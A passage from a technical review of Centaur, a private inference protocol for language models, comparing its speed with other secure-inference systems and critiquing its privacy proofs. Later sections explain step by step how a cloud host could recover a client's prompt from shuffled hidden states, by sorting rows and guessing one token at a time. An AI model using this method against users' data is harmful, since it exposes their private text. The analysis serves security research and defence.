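| GPT-2 Large, local | 18.10 | 90.28 | 122.37 | 486.72 |
| GPT-2 Large, long-distance | 285.55 | 1,654.64 | 1,922.50 | 8,114.38 |

Centaur is 5 to 30 times as fast as the others. The gap is largest with Puma on the slow link, where Puma takes 77 minutes for one BERT-large inference. MPCFormer comes closest to Centaur but loses accuracy.

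The long-distance figures matter more for Centaur because its owner and host must be independent. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) argue in *Beyond Latency* that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place, and treat long-distance links as the normal case. Two data centres may well have a faster link than 100 megabits per second, so a real deployment would probably fall between the two settings.

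### Where Centaur saves time

The breakdown for BERT-large on the local network shows which parts of the design matter most.

| Seconds | Centaur | MPCFormer | SecFormer | Puma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.06 | 4.67 | 4.53 | 4.61 |
| Linear layers and attention products | 6.41 | 13.93 | 12.60 | 11.78 |
| Softmax | 1.92 | 12.85 | 6.31 | 171.08 |
| GELU | 0.66 | 1.49 | 38.42 | 44.09 |
| LayerNorm | 0.71 | 16.55 | 7.62 | 6.08 |
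| Output layer | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Centaur is 228 seconds faster than Puma, and 218 of those seconds come from softmax, GELU and LayerNorm, which the host computes on shuffled numbers. About 10 seconds come from the linear layers and the embedding, which need no messages because the weights are permuted. These account for a larger share of the time saved compared with MPCFormer, 12 of 40 seconds.

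Part of PermLLM's saving in the linear layers comes from an inefficiency in CrypTen, where the parties mask and exchange the weight matrices again for every query, although the weights never change. Zheng and colleagues noticed this overhead when they tested MPCFormer. In PermLLM, the parties exchange the masked weights once, in advance, and afterwards send only masked activations.

The same change would help the other protocols considerably. For BERT-base, Luo and colleagues report 2.8 gigabytes of traffic in those protocols' linear layers and attention products. The linear layers contain 85 million weights, and exchanging them in masked form takes about 1.3 gigabytes. The remaining 1.5 gigabytes is as much as Centaur sends for these steps. Centaur doesn't send masked activations for the linear layers, but it sends about the same amount of data to shuffle the attention scores.

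On the slow link, Centaur spends most of its time sending data. BERT-large has 24 layers with 11 rounds of messages each, and each message takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, so the delay adds up to about 11 seconds. Computation takes at most 10 seconds, the time the whole inference took on the local network. That leaves about 130 of the 152 seconds for transmission, so increasing bandwidth would help much more than reducing delay.

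### How much data the parties send

| Gigabytes per inference | Centaur | MPCFormer | SecFormer | Puma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 6.4 | 22.4 | 94.0 |
| BERT-large | 6.4 | 15.8 | 47.7 | 231.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 11.7 | 29.4 | 77.2 | 414.9 |

These amounts do not fit the reported running times. Sending 6.4 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes more than 500 seconds, or half that if both servers send at full speed throughout, but Luo and colleagues report 152 seconds for BERT-large.

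The traffic figures match a text of 512 tokens, but the running times were probably measured on a text of 128 tokens. At 512 tokens, the messages for GELU in BERT-large would take about 48 seconds on the slow link, because the host cannot reply until it has the owner's share. The measured time is 14 seconds, which almost exactly matches the 12 seconds of transmission and 2 seconds of delay expected for 128 tokens. A 512-token text would therefore probably take much longer than the reported times.

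The larger models in these tests also seem to have been narrower than the real ones. GELU traffic grows exactly in proportion to the number of layers, doubling from BERT-base to BERT-large and tripling from BERT-base to GPT-2 Large. But the real models also differ in the width of their feed-forward layers, which have 3,072, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers per token, respectively. Luo and colleagues apparently used 3,072 for all three. Correcting this would slow every protocol somewhat, and Puma and SecFormer more than Centaur, because GELU takes them longer.

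The client's Beaver triples add to this traffic. For a 128-token text in BERT-base, they are about 0.13 gigabytes for each server. A client with a 100-megabit connection would need more than 20 seconds to upload them, while the inference itself takes 61 seconds on a link of that speed. If the servers generated most of the random numbers from short seeds, the upload would take about 5 seconds.

### One token from LLaMA-7B

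The largest model that Luo and colleagues tested is LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. They tested it on a much faster network, with a bandwidth of 20 gigabits per second and a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds. Given eight input tokens, Centaur took 3.02 seconds to produce one new token and sent 0.39 gigabytes. According to Luo and colleagues, Puma would take about 200 seconds and send 1.79 gigabytes under the same conditions.

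With 16 input tokens, Centaur's time more than doubled to 6.81 seconds, and its traffic rose to 0.54 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes only about 0.2 seconds on this network, so most of the added time must come from work on the servers. Luo and colleagues do not explain the slowdown.

PermLLM achieves a similar speed on a much slower network. Zheng and colleagues ran it with ChatGLM-6B, a model of about the same size, on a server with three Nvidia L20 graphics processors. Each token took about 3 seconds at 1 gigabit per second with a 10-millisecond round trip, and about 7 seconds at 100 megabits per second with a 20-millisecond round trip. Centaur's 0.39 gigabytes would take about 3 seconds to send over the faster link and about 30 seconds over the slower one, not counting computation. However, PermLLM requires the user's computer to take part in every layer.

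The two tests also measure different tasks. Zheng and colleagues generated replies of 20 tokens to prompts of 6 to 62 tokens. After the first token, PermLLM's cache of keys and values kept the pace constant. Each token required about 20 megabytes of traffic. (The paper writes "Mb", but its figures for single operations only make sense as megabytes.)

Centaur has no such cache, so the servers must reprocess the whole text for every new token. If traffic keeps growing with text length as it did in the three LLaMA tests, a 20-token reply to an eight-token prompt would require sending about 11 gigabytes, compared with roughly 0.4 for PermLLM. Luo and colleagues did not test longer LLaMA prompts or replies of more than one token. The other models they tested have at most 774 million weights, which is small by current standards.

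### Faster fully cryptographic systems

Luo and colleagues did not compare Centaur with the fastest fully cryptographic systems. Huang and colleagues tested three of these on Nvidia A6000 graphics processors: SIGMA, NEXUS and an optimised version of CrypTen.

SIGMA, published in 2024, uses *function secret sharing*. Before the query, a dealer splits each nonlinear function into two keys, one for each server. Each server evaluates its key on a masked input, and the two results are shares of the answer. The servers exchange few messages during the query, but the keys are large and the servers can use each one only once.

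NEXUS, published in 2025, uses homomorphic encryption to run the whole model on a single server. Network speed therefore hardly matters, but the computation is very slow.

The next table gives the time for one BERT-base inference. Huang and colleagues used 128 tokens, and Centaur's times are probably for the same length. The figures in brackets include the time to prepare triples or keys.

| Seconds | Graphics processor | Local network | Long-distance link |
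|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | A100 | 3.9 | 61 |
| MPCFormer | A100 | 24 | 497 |
| SecFormer | A100 | 33 | 581 |
| Puma | A100 | 120 | 2,023 |
| Optimised CrypTen | A6000 | 8.2 (9.1) | 232 (243) |
| SIGMA | A6000 | 2.3 (24) | 47 (301) |
| NEXUS | A6000 | 149 | 149 |

The networks differ. Huang and colleagues assumed 8 gigabits per second and 0.02 milliseconds for the local network, and 560 megabits per second and 70 milliseconds for the long-distance link. They calculated communication time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. The NEXUS figure is partly an estimate because the largest layer did not fit in one graphics processor's memory.

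In the table, SIGMA answers a query faster than Centaur on a local network, and it reveals no activations. The optimised CrypTen takes only about twice as long as Centaur, whereas Puma takes 30 times as long.

Centaur's remaining advantage over SIGMA is that it needs less data sent in preparation. SIGMA needs about 17 gigabytes of keys for a single BERT-base inference, and sending them over the long-distance link takes more than four minutes. Centaur's triples for a text of this length total about 0.27 gigabytes for both servers. The dealer can send SIGMA's keys during quiet periods if queries arrive only occasionally, but if they arrive continuously, the servers run out of keys and have to wait.

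Processing many texts at once also narrows the gap. On a link with a 70-millisecond delay and a speed of 8 gigabits per second, the optimised CrypTen takes 186 seconds for one text but about 7 seconds per text in a batch of 128, because all the texts share the same rounds of messages. A hospital that sorts its discharge letters overnight could work this way. Centaur would benefit less from batching on a slow link, where it spends most of its time sending data rather than waiting.

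*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), presented at NDSS, combines homomorphic encryption for matrix products with secret sharing for the nonlinear functions. It runs on CPUs, without GPUs, and sends 6.4 gigabytes for a 128-token BERT-base inference. Generating one token with LLaMA-7B takes about eight minutes.

*SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025) keeps everything in secret shares and builds on CrypTen, as Luo and colleagues do. Its main improvement is a softmax that takes the same number of rounds however long the text is. Most earlier protocols first find the largest score in each row, which takes more rounds for longer texts. In tests on BERT, GPT-2 and an image model, SHAFT ran about as fast as SIGMA and sent 25 to 41 percent less data. It was 4.6 to 5.3 times as fast as BumbleBee on local networks and 2.9 to 4.4 times as fast on long-distance links.

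Larger models are still slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) collects published costs for models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The table lists these costs beside the results for Centaur and PermLLM.

| System | Conditions | Time per token | Data per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | A100s, 20 Gbit/s, eight input tokens | 3 s | 0.39 GB |
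| PermLLM | L20s, 1 Gbit/s, after the first token | 3 s | 0.02 GB |
| SIGMA | graphics processors, without preparation | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| NEXUS | four A100s, 32 queries at once | 52 s | not listed |
| Puma | 20 Gbit/s, after the first token | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

NEXUS would need about 28 minutes per token for a single query. The 832 seconds (about 14 minutes) for BumbleBee is well above the eight minutes in its abstract, which shows how much these figures depend on the test used.

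Newer work concentrates on generating text and on larger models. CryptoGen (2026) keeps an encrypted cache of keys and values. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) again combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 systems that run complete language models under homomorphic encryption. The largest model has 8 billion weights.

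Das and colleagues find that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. They estimate that with a 70-billion-weight model, SIGMA would take about two minutes per token and need 1.4 terabytes of keys, Puma would take 27 minutes per token, and BumbleBee would take more than two hours. Without protection, a model of that size produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

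### Which speed-ups are comparable

Das and colleagues also examined whether published results in this field can be compared at all. They took 62 systems and checked each of the 1,891 possible pairs against eight criteria:

- what the system protects
- which parties take part and how they might misbehave
- the type of model
- whether the system alters or approximates the model
- which costs the authors count
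- whether they spread costs over many queries
- the network
- whether they report enough detail

Only 395 pairs ran the same type of model, and only one pair, NEXUS and Euston, met all eight criteria. Euston also uses homomorphic encryption. The pair met the criteria because Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Euston*, reimplemented NEXUS for their own tests. Even these two papers differ on whether the running time includes the user's preparation. When Das and colleagues assumed that every unreported detail matched, the number of comparable pairs rose only to 93.

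They also found that better cryptography contributed to the reported speed-ups in 49 of the 62 papers. Each of those speed-ups also depended on something else, such as a simplified model, different hardware or a measurement that left out some of the running time or data sent.

Centaur is not among the 62 systems, but the same criteria apply to it. Luo and colleagues ran all four protocols on the same machines and networks, which makes their comparison better controlled than most. It still fails the criteria because the protocols differ in what they protect. Unlike the other three, Centaur shows the host shuffled activations. MPCFormer and SecFormer also alter the model. SecFormer's times may be too favourable as well, since Kei and Chow point out that its tests used a truncation method in CrypTen that other researchers had found insecure.

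The comparison with Puma is therefore the most informative of the three. Centaur and Puma both keep the original model, so the factor of 24 to 30 for BERT-large mainly measures how much time the servers save when one of them may see shuffled activations. The factor depends heavily on the speed of Puma's protocols for softmax and GELU, which newer systems have improved on. A current estimate would require running Centaur, SHAFT and SIGMA on the same hardware and including the client's triples and the dealer's keys in the measurements.

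## What is proved about each party's privacy

Centaur gets most of its speed from letting the cloud host see shuffled activations. Luo and colleagues prove that the model owner learns nothing about the client's text. Their proof for the host covers only the data that stays secret-shared. For the shuffled activations, they rely on the number of possible permutations, a statistical inequality and attack experiments.

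### The model owner

Cryptographers usually prove privacy by *simulation*. A party's *view* consists of its inputs, its random numbers and every message it receives. A simulator is a program that generates a view using only what the party is entitled to know. If no feasible test can distinguish simulated views from real ones, the party learns nothing from the real messages that it could not have generated itself.

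The owner is entitled to know its own weights and permutations and the length of the text, which it can tell from the size of the shares. Its simulator can invent everything else by drawing random numbers, because every message that reaches the owner looks random:

| Message to the owner | Why it looks random |
|---|---|
| Share of the one-hot text | The client draws it at random |
| Shares of the Beaver triples | The client draws new ones for every product |
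| The host's masked shares during a multiplication | The owner does not know the host's share of the mask |
| Share of the result of softmax, GELU or LayerNorm | The host draws it at random |

In the earlier multiplication of 7 by 5, for example, the host masked its share 45 with 52 and sent 93. If the secret had been 8, the host's share would have been 46, and a mask of 53 would also have produced 93. Both masks were equally likely, so the message doesn't help the owner decide between 7 and 8.

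Luo and colleagues do not write out a simulator for the whole protocol. They cite existing proofs for adding and multiplying shares and combine them using a 2001 theorem by Ran Canetti. They make this argument only for the linear layers, but it extends easily to the owner's side of the nonlinear steps, where the owner receives only a new random share.

In the ACL version of Centaur, the host reconstructs the shuffled activations, and the proof of the owner's privacy depends on this. Thomas and colleagues describe Centaur as if the owner reconstructed them.

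### The cloud host

The same proof works for the host as long as the data stays in shares. It fails when the owner sends the host its share of a shuffled activation and the host adds the two shares together. Suppose the small model from the earlier example applied GELU right after the embedding. The host would reconstruct (3, 1, 4) for "cough" and (2, 5, 8) for "fever". A simulator that does not know the word could only guess which row to produce, and anyone who knew the word would notice when it guessed wrong.

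Luo and colleagues state their theorem for both servers, but only for intermediate results held in shares. A theorem about everything the host sees would also have to give its simulator the permuted weights and shuffled activations. The proof would then work, apart from rounding effects, and would show that the host learns nothing beyond these weights and activations. It would not show how much of the text they reveal.

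Luo and colleagues concede in their limitations section that a permutation-based method "cannot directly achieve theoretical security". They are less cautious in their appendix, where they say they demonstrate "both theoretically and experimentally" that the shuffled activations do not leak the client's data.

### The client

The theorem does not cover the client, which receives the permutation π and both shares of the answer. The owner draws π without regard to the weights, so the client learns nothing about them from π alone. But the answer depends on the weights, and a simulation proof would not limit what the client can infer from it, because the simulator would also be given the answer. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the client has no access to any information about the weights is therefore too strong for any service that returns answers.

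The two shares of the answer can also reveal more than their sum. With GPT-2 Large, the owner's share has 50,257 numbers for each token, but the owner computes them all from 1,280 random numbers and the secret embedding table. They are therefore not independent, and their pattern depends on the table. The servers could prevent this leak by agreeing on a new row of random numbers, which the owner adds to its share and the host subtracts from its own, leaving the sum unchanged. Luo and colleagues describe the output layer only for BERT and do not include this step.

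### What two parties could learn together

The proof for the owner assumes that it does not pool its data with the host. The table shows what each pair could learn.

| Parties that collude | Target | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and host | Client | The full text and the answer |
| Host and client | Owner | The weights, in a form that works like the original |
| Host and one client | Other clients | Hidden states in their original order |
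| Owner and client | Host | Nothing, because the host has no secret |

The owner and the host can reconstruct the one-hot text just by adding their shares, which takes one addition per entry. The client could not detect this.

The host and the client can use π to restore the order of the embedding table, the attention weights and the LayerNorm parameters. They do not know π₂, which shuffles the numbers inside the feed-forward layer, but they do not need it because the layer computes the original result as long as both of its matrices use the same shuffled order.

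They can also recover the biases for queries, keys and values, which the owner gives the host only as shares. The client knows the mask A and the host has seen Q − A, so together they can compute Q. The host can already compute Q without its bias, and subtracting this from Q gives the bias. The same method works for K and V.

Luo and colleagues assume that the host and clients do not collude. They make this assumption to protect the owner's weights, but each client's privacy also depends on it, because the owner gives every client the same π. A dishonest client could pass π to the host, which could then put the hidden states of every other client's text back in order.

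### The number of permutations

For a model with d features, Luo and colleagues put the host's chance of recovering the original embedding table or attention weights at 1 in d!. For the feed-forward matrices, which π₂ also shuffles, the chance is 1 in (d! × k!). They make a similar argument for the activations.

These figures describe an attacker who guesses blindly. A letter-substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because the letter frequencies survive the substitution. A shuffle likewise leaves much of a row unchanged:

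| | Original row | Shuffled row | Sum | Largest value | Sorted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 1, 4, 3 | 3, 1, 4 | 8 | 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| fever | 5, 8, 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 2, 5, 8 |

A host that knows the original rows can identify the word from any of the last three columns without finding π, so the number of possible values of π does not matter.

Zheng and colleagues, who proposed computing on shuffled values in 2021, acknowledge that a shuffle preserves the set of values. They rely on mixing the values of many samples in one shuffle. They also tested an attack on shuffled activations from images of handwritten digits. The attacker had 3,000 similar images and looked for those that best matched each shuffled activation. With one image per shuffle, the attack seems to have succeeded for one of ten images. That image was unusually dark, which probably made its activations unusually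 small, and shuffling did not hide their size. With several images per shuffle, the matches looked random.

In Centaur, the host sees each token's values in a separate row, without this kind of mixing. This matches the weaker case in that test.

The count also doesn't matter if the owner's model is public, because the host can compare the original weights with the shuffled ones. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes STIP's security as collapsing for open-source models. Centaur shuffles its weights with a similar fixed permutation and has the same weakness.

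### Distance correlation

The statistical argument uses *distance correlation*, a measure from *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2008). It measures whether samples that are far apart in one quantity also tend to be far apart in the other. It is zero only if the two quantities are independent, whereas ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships and can be zero for quantities that clearly depend on each other. The editorial *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010) explains the measure with several examples.

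For n samples of X and Y, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every two samples of X, and do the same for Y. This gives two n × n tables.
2. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the results A and B.
3. Multiply matching entries of A and B and take the average. This is V²(X, Y).
4. Divide V²(X, Y) by √(V²(X, X) · V²(Y, Y)).

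Zheng and colleagues stop after these four steps, while the usual definition also takes the square root. Suppose X takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and Y is the absolute value of X: 1, 0 and 1. Their ordinary correlation is zero, but the four steps give 0.32, or 0.56 after taking the square root.

Luo and colleagues cite the following inequality from Zheng and colleagues, where E is an average and Dcor is distance correlation:

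E[Dcor(o, oW_Aπ)] ≤ E[Dcor(o, oW_B)]

On the left of the inequality, a random linear layer W_A turns the d numbers in o into d new numbers, and π shuffles them. On the right, a random layer W_B reduces o to a single number. The inequality means that, on average, the shuffled numbers depend on o no more strongly than the single number does. Luo and colleagues regard reducing data to one number as private, citing two papers on clustering. Since all data in Centaur passes through at least one linear layer before the host sees it, they conclude that the shuffled activations are private too.

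Zheng and colleagues derive the inequality by splitting a shuffled row into its mean and a remainder. For example, (2, 5, 8) is (5, 5, 5) plus (−3, 0, 3). Shuffling leaves the mean unchanged but gives the remainder a nearly random direction. They assume that the remainder is almost independent of the original data, so only the mean carries information about it. The mean of a random layer's outputs is a random weighted sum of its inputs, like the single number on the right side of the inequality.

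The result is therefore approximate, and Zheng and colleagues write it with ≲. Luo and colleagues replace the ≲ with an exact ≤ and say that the result holds for any vector. Simulations by Zheng and colleagues on four kinds of artificial data agreed with the approximate version. In two networks trained on handwritten digits, shuffling reduced the distance correlation between images and activations from about 0.8 to about 0.03.

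However, those results depend on drawing a new permutation each time. Centaur uses the same π for every token and every query, and applying the same shuffle to two rows does not change the distance between them. The rows for "cough" and "fever", (1, 4, 3) and (5, 8, 2), are √33 apart, or about 5.7. After the same shuffle they are (3, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 8), which are also √33 apart. Shuffling only "cough" changes the distance to √57, or about 7.5.

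Distance correlation depends only on distances, so shuffling with a fixed π does not change it. In the digit networks it would have stayed at about 0.8. The inequality therefore does not support Centaur's use of π and π₂.

### Three further objections

Thomas and colleagues raise three other objections, which would apply even if Centaur drew a new permutation each time. They make the same objections to STIP, since Yuan and colleagues cite the same inequality.

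**A single number can be enough to identify a word.** In the small example, adding up each row gives 8 for "cough" and 15 for "fever", so the sum alone reveals the word. Thomas and colleagues prove a more general result about random weighted sums. Let x and y be two hidden states with d features, and let w be a row of random weights with no preferred direction. For any k above zero, the chance that

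|w·x − w·y| ≥ k · (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |x_d − y_d|)

is at least the chance that a single weight is larger than k√d in size. The proof rotates the space so that the difference between x and y lies along one axis, which leaves only one weight to consider.

For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 features, and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the chance that two sums differ by at least 1/64 of the total difference between the hidden states is at least 32 percent. The chance that they differ by at least 1/32 of it is at least 5 percent. These guarantees are modest, since an attacker has to distinguish more than 128,000 tokens, not just two. Thomas and colleagues call it plausible that their attack would work on such sums, but they did not test it. Luo and colleagues need such an attack to fail, and the clustering papers they cite do not establish that it would for text.

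**Low distance correlation does not prevent reconstruction.** Thomas and colleagues call X δ-reconstructible from Y if some function of Y almost always gives X to within δ. They then construct two pairs of variables:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | W, standard normal | Y, symmetric around zero and never more than δ from it |
| Visible variable | ρW plus a little independent noise, with ρ above 0.945 | The size of Y without its sign |
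| Distance correlation | Above 0.841 | Below 0.841 |
| δ-reconstructible | No | Yes |

In the first pair, the noise occasionally makes any estimate of W wrong by more than δ. In the second, an attacker can always guess zero and be within δ of Y. The example is valid but somewhat artificial, because this guess works without looking at the visible variable.

A low distance correlation does not prevent exact recovery of the data. Suppose a code book assigns each of 50,000 words a different random number. Words with similar meanings do not get similar numbers, so the distance correlation between meaning and number is close to zero, but anyone with the code book can recover every word exactly from its number.

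The inequality also describes an average over random layers, and a particular layer may leak much more. Zheng and colleagues justify using random weights by noting that networks start training with them, but the owner's weights are the result of training.

**The inequality does not cover attention.** It applies to one row of numbers passing through one linear layer, but a Transformer processes a whole text and mixes information between tokens. A useful guarantee would have to cover full tables of n tokens by d features. In text generators, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can work out the text one token at a time. Thomas and colleagues use this to successfully attack shuffled hidden states.

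### Attacks on shuffled activations

Luo and colleagues also tested three existing attacks on activations from the first Transformer layer. The attacker could inspect and query the owner's model and practise on a collection of news articles.

- *SIP* trains a small neural network to turn activations back into text.
- *EIA* starts with a dummy text and adjusts its tokens until the model produces activations close to the observed ones.
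- *BRE* does the same but adjusts the embedded text instead of the tokens.

They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the original is "the patient denies chest pain" and the attack returns "patient has chest pain", the shared sequence is "patient chest pain". That is three of the original's five words and three of the attack's four, for a combined score of 67 percent.

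Each score in the table is an average over attention scores, attention output, GELU input and feed-forward output. The inputs were questions and passages from QNLI for BERT-large and Wikipedia articles for GPT-2 Large. The last column shows how the attacks scored on random numbers instead of activations.

| ROUGE-L, percent | Original order | Shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SIP | 84.09 | 3.86 | 3.91 |
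| BERT-large, EIA | 59.24 | 2.58 | 2.13 |
| BERT-large, BRE | 38.45 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 Large, SIP | 87.64 | 5.40 | 5.18 |
| GPT-2 Large, EIA | 90.99 | 6.39 | 3.85 |
| GPT-2 Large, BRE | 75.47 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

EIA scored 100 percent on BERT's attention scores alone in their original order and 1.37 percent after shuffling. The paper's text reports the 100 percent for GPT-2, but its table gives 96.70 percent for that model. BRE's results for attention scores are identical for the two models, including the margins of error, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

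Some individual results differ from the averages. On GPT-2's shuffled attention output, SIP scored 12.90 percent, compared with 2.69 percent for random numbers. On a second collection of Wikipedia articles, it scored 11.58 percent, compared with 1.20 percent. The attack may have recovered real information, or it may only have produced more common words. The random baseline is also unstable. For SIP on GPT-2's attention scores, it was 14.65 percent on one collection and 0.09 percent on the other.

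The main weakness of these tests is that the attacks were not designed for shuffled data. EIA looks for a text whose activations match the observed ones feature by feature. Suppose the word is "fever" and the host sees (2, 5, 8). The attack compares this with the original rows:

| Candidate | Distance in original order | Distance after sorting both rows |
|---|---|---|
| cough (1, 4, 3) | 5.2 | 4.6 |
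| fever (5, 8, 2) | 7.3 | 0 |

In the original order, the wrong word is closer. Sorting both rows before comparing them is enough to find the right one.

SIP would need even less adaptation. Luo and colleagues call their attacker "overly idealized", but the real host has the permuted weights, which their attacker lacks. The host could run its own copy of the model on news articles and train SIP on the resulting activations. Apart from the effect of the few biases the host lacks, these activations would match the client's, including the shuffled order of their features. A neural network can learn from features in any fixed order, so π and π₂ would offer little protection.

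Luo and colleagues write that nobody had yet broken the shuffled activations of a Transformer, but Thomas and colleagues published their attack in May 2025, two months before the ACL conference.

### Searches for the permutation

Luo and colleagues also tried to find the permutation itself. They first checked whether features have recognisable distributions, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The averages for BERT-large and GPT-2 Large were between 0.04 and 0.08, and the classifiers they trained to tell the features apart failed.

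But features with the same distribution can still be easy to distinguish. Suppose one feature is 1 for "cough" and 5 for "fever", and another is 5 for "cough" and 1 for "fever". Over many texts their distributions may be identical, but an attacker who knows which row belongs to which word can tell them apart.

They then ran two kinds of search. A genetic algorithm repeatedly altered the best candidate permutations, and a gradient method adjusted a continuous approximation of a permutation. Each search needed a way to measure progress. The table shows how much text the attacker could recover with the best permutation found.

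| Signal | Genetic algorithm, ROUGE-L | Gradient method, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A model that estimates how shuffled the data is | 1.02 | 6.87 |
| Known rows for the most frequent token | 8.23 | 7.85 |
| Known rows for the five most frequent tokens | 14.54 | 9.87 |
| Distance from the true permutation | 11.45 | not tested |
| Similarity to the true text | 28.41 | 18.23 |

A real attacker would not have the last two signals. Luo and colleagues included them as controls and concluded from the low scores that the permutation is hard to find even with perfect guidance.

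The controls suggest instead that the searches were poor. If the distance from the true permutation is the number of features out of place, an attacker can swap two features at a time and keep each swap that lowers the number. For 768 features, this finds the exact permutation in fewer than 300,000 trials, which a computer can run quickly. If a search is given this distance and still recovers only 11 percent of the text, its result is little evidence of how well the permutation resists better methods.

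Luo and colleagues give another reason why known tokens should not help much: attention mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the same token produces different activations in different sentences. This is true of the activations they attacked, but not of the embedded text, which the host also reconstructs for the first LayerNorm, before any attention. Each row of the embedded text depends only on the token and its position, so the same token in the same position gives the host almost the same numbers every time.

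## How the cloud host can recover the client's text

The cloud host can read the client's text without finding the permutation. It guesses the text, runs the guess through the model and checks whether the resulting activations match those it has seen. Thomas and colleagues used this method to build an attack that recovers almost every prompt exactly. In Centaur, the host may not need to run the model, because the first activations it reconstructs come almost directly from a table it already has.

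### Text recovery without shuffling

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests four attacks that try to recover text from a model's hidden states. Some system designers have treated hidden states as safe to share because they are long rows of numbers with no visible resemblance to the words behind them. Two of the attacks, one for early layers and one for deep layers, start from a dummy input and adjust it until the model produces the observed hidden states. The third works without the model's own weights, by using a related model from which the target was derived. The fourth trains a separate model to translate hidden states into text.

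Dong and colleagues tried the attacks on six language models, with prompts from medical consultations and coding help. From a middle layer of Llama-3, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 score of 86.88 percent. F1 combines the share of the original tokens that an attack finds with the share of its output that is correct. None of the four defences they tried fully prevented recovery.

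The problem also affects services that divide a model's layers among several computers, where each computer receives hidden states from the one before. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) develops attacks for three kinds of participant in such a service. The weakest participant can make only a few queries and has no sample texts for developing the attack.

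Attacks that adjust an input or train a network to turn hidden states back into text usually recover only an approximation of the text. Thomas and colleagues cite one such network that reached an F1 score of about 60 percent on hidden states near the last layers of two models. Their own attack tests exact candidates, so when it succeeds it returns the original text word for word.

### Guessing one token at a time

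The attack relies on the causal mask in text generators. Because of the mask, the first hidden state in any layer depends only on the first token, the second depends only on the first two, and so on. An attacker who knows the weights and sees the hidden states of one layer can proceed as follows:

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model as a one-token text, up to the observed layer. Keep the token whose hidden state matches the first observed row.
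2. Put that token first and try every token in second place. Keep the one whose hidden state matches the second observed row.
3. Continue in this way to the end of the text.

If the host guesses the text one token at a time, it has to test at most V × N candidates, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and N is the number in the text. Guessing the whole text at once would take V^N. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt would require at most 12.8 million candidates one token at a time, compared with about 10²⁷⁰ all at once.

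Thomas and colleagues made the search much faster by using a language model to rank the possible next tokens and trying the likeliest first. The attacker typically finds the right token after about 100 tries, compared with 128,000 for a search in arbitrary order. The attacker can also store the keys and values of tokens already found and reuse them for every new candidate, which made the attack about 20 times as fast in a test on ten prompts. With both improvements, decoding a 50-token prompt took about two minutes instead of many hours.

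The match is rarely exact. Computers round after each addition, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two runs of one model on the same text can differ slightly. Thomas and colleagues therefore measure the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. They accept the first candidate whose distance falls below a threshold, or the closest candidate if none does. They chose each layer's threshold using 50 practice prompts, and an attacker could do the same.

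### Sorting removes the shuffle

If the observed rows are in shuffled order, the attacker sorts both rows from smallest to largest before comparing them. Sorting gives the same result for every order of the same numbers, so the attacker doesn't need to know the order the owner chose.

Suppose the model has four features and the client's text begins "patient denies". The attacker has already found "patient". The second hidden state for "patient denies" is (2, 7, 1, 4), but after shuffling and a little rounding error the attacker sees (7.1, 1.0, 3.9, 2.0). The sorted values are (1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 7.1). The table compares them with three candidates.

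| Second token | Hidden state | L1 distance, unsorted | Sorted hidden state | L1 distance, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports | 6, 2, 5, 3 | 4.2 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4.2 |
| has | 0, 5, 8, 3 | 16.2 | 0, 3, 5, 8 | 4.0 |
| denies | 2, 7, 1, 4 | 16.0 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.2 |

"Reports" looks like the best match without sorting, but after sorting only "denies" is close, and the remaining difference of 0.2 is rounding error. The attacker adds "denies" to the text and moves on to the third token.

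Sorting does discard information. It never increases the L1 distance between two rows, so rounding errors do no more harm than before, but it can also bring wrong candidates closer. In the example, the distance for "has" falls from 16.2 to 4.0. The attack would fail if many tokens had nearly the same sorted hidden state. If two candidates matched at every step, a 50-token prompt would leave 2⁵⁰ possible texts, or about 10¹⁵. Thomas and colleagues call hidden states *non-colliding* if such matches do not occur. Their results show that this property nearly always holds in the two models they tested, but they do not give a mathematical proof of it.

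Shuffling the rows as well, so that the tokens are no longer in text order, adds little protection. Because of the causal mask, only one row depends on the first token alone. The attacker compares each one-token candidate with every row, removes the row that matches, and then looks for the second token among the remaining rows.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

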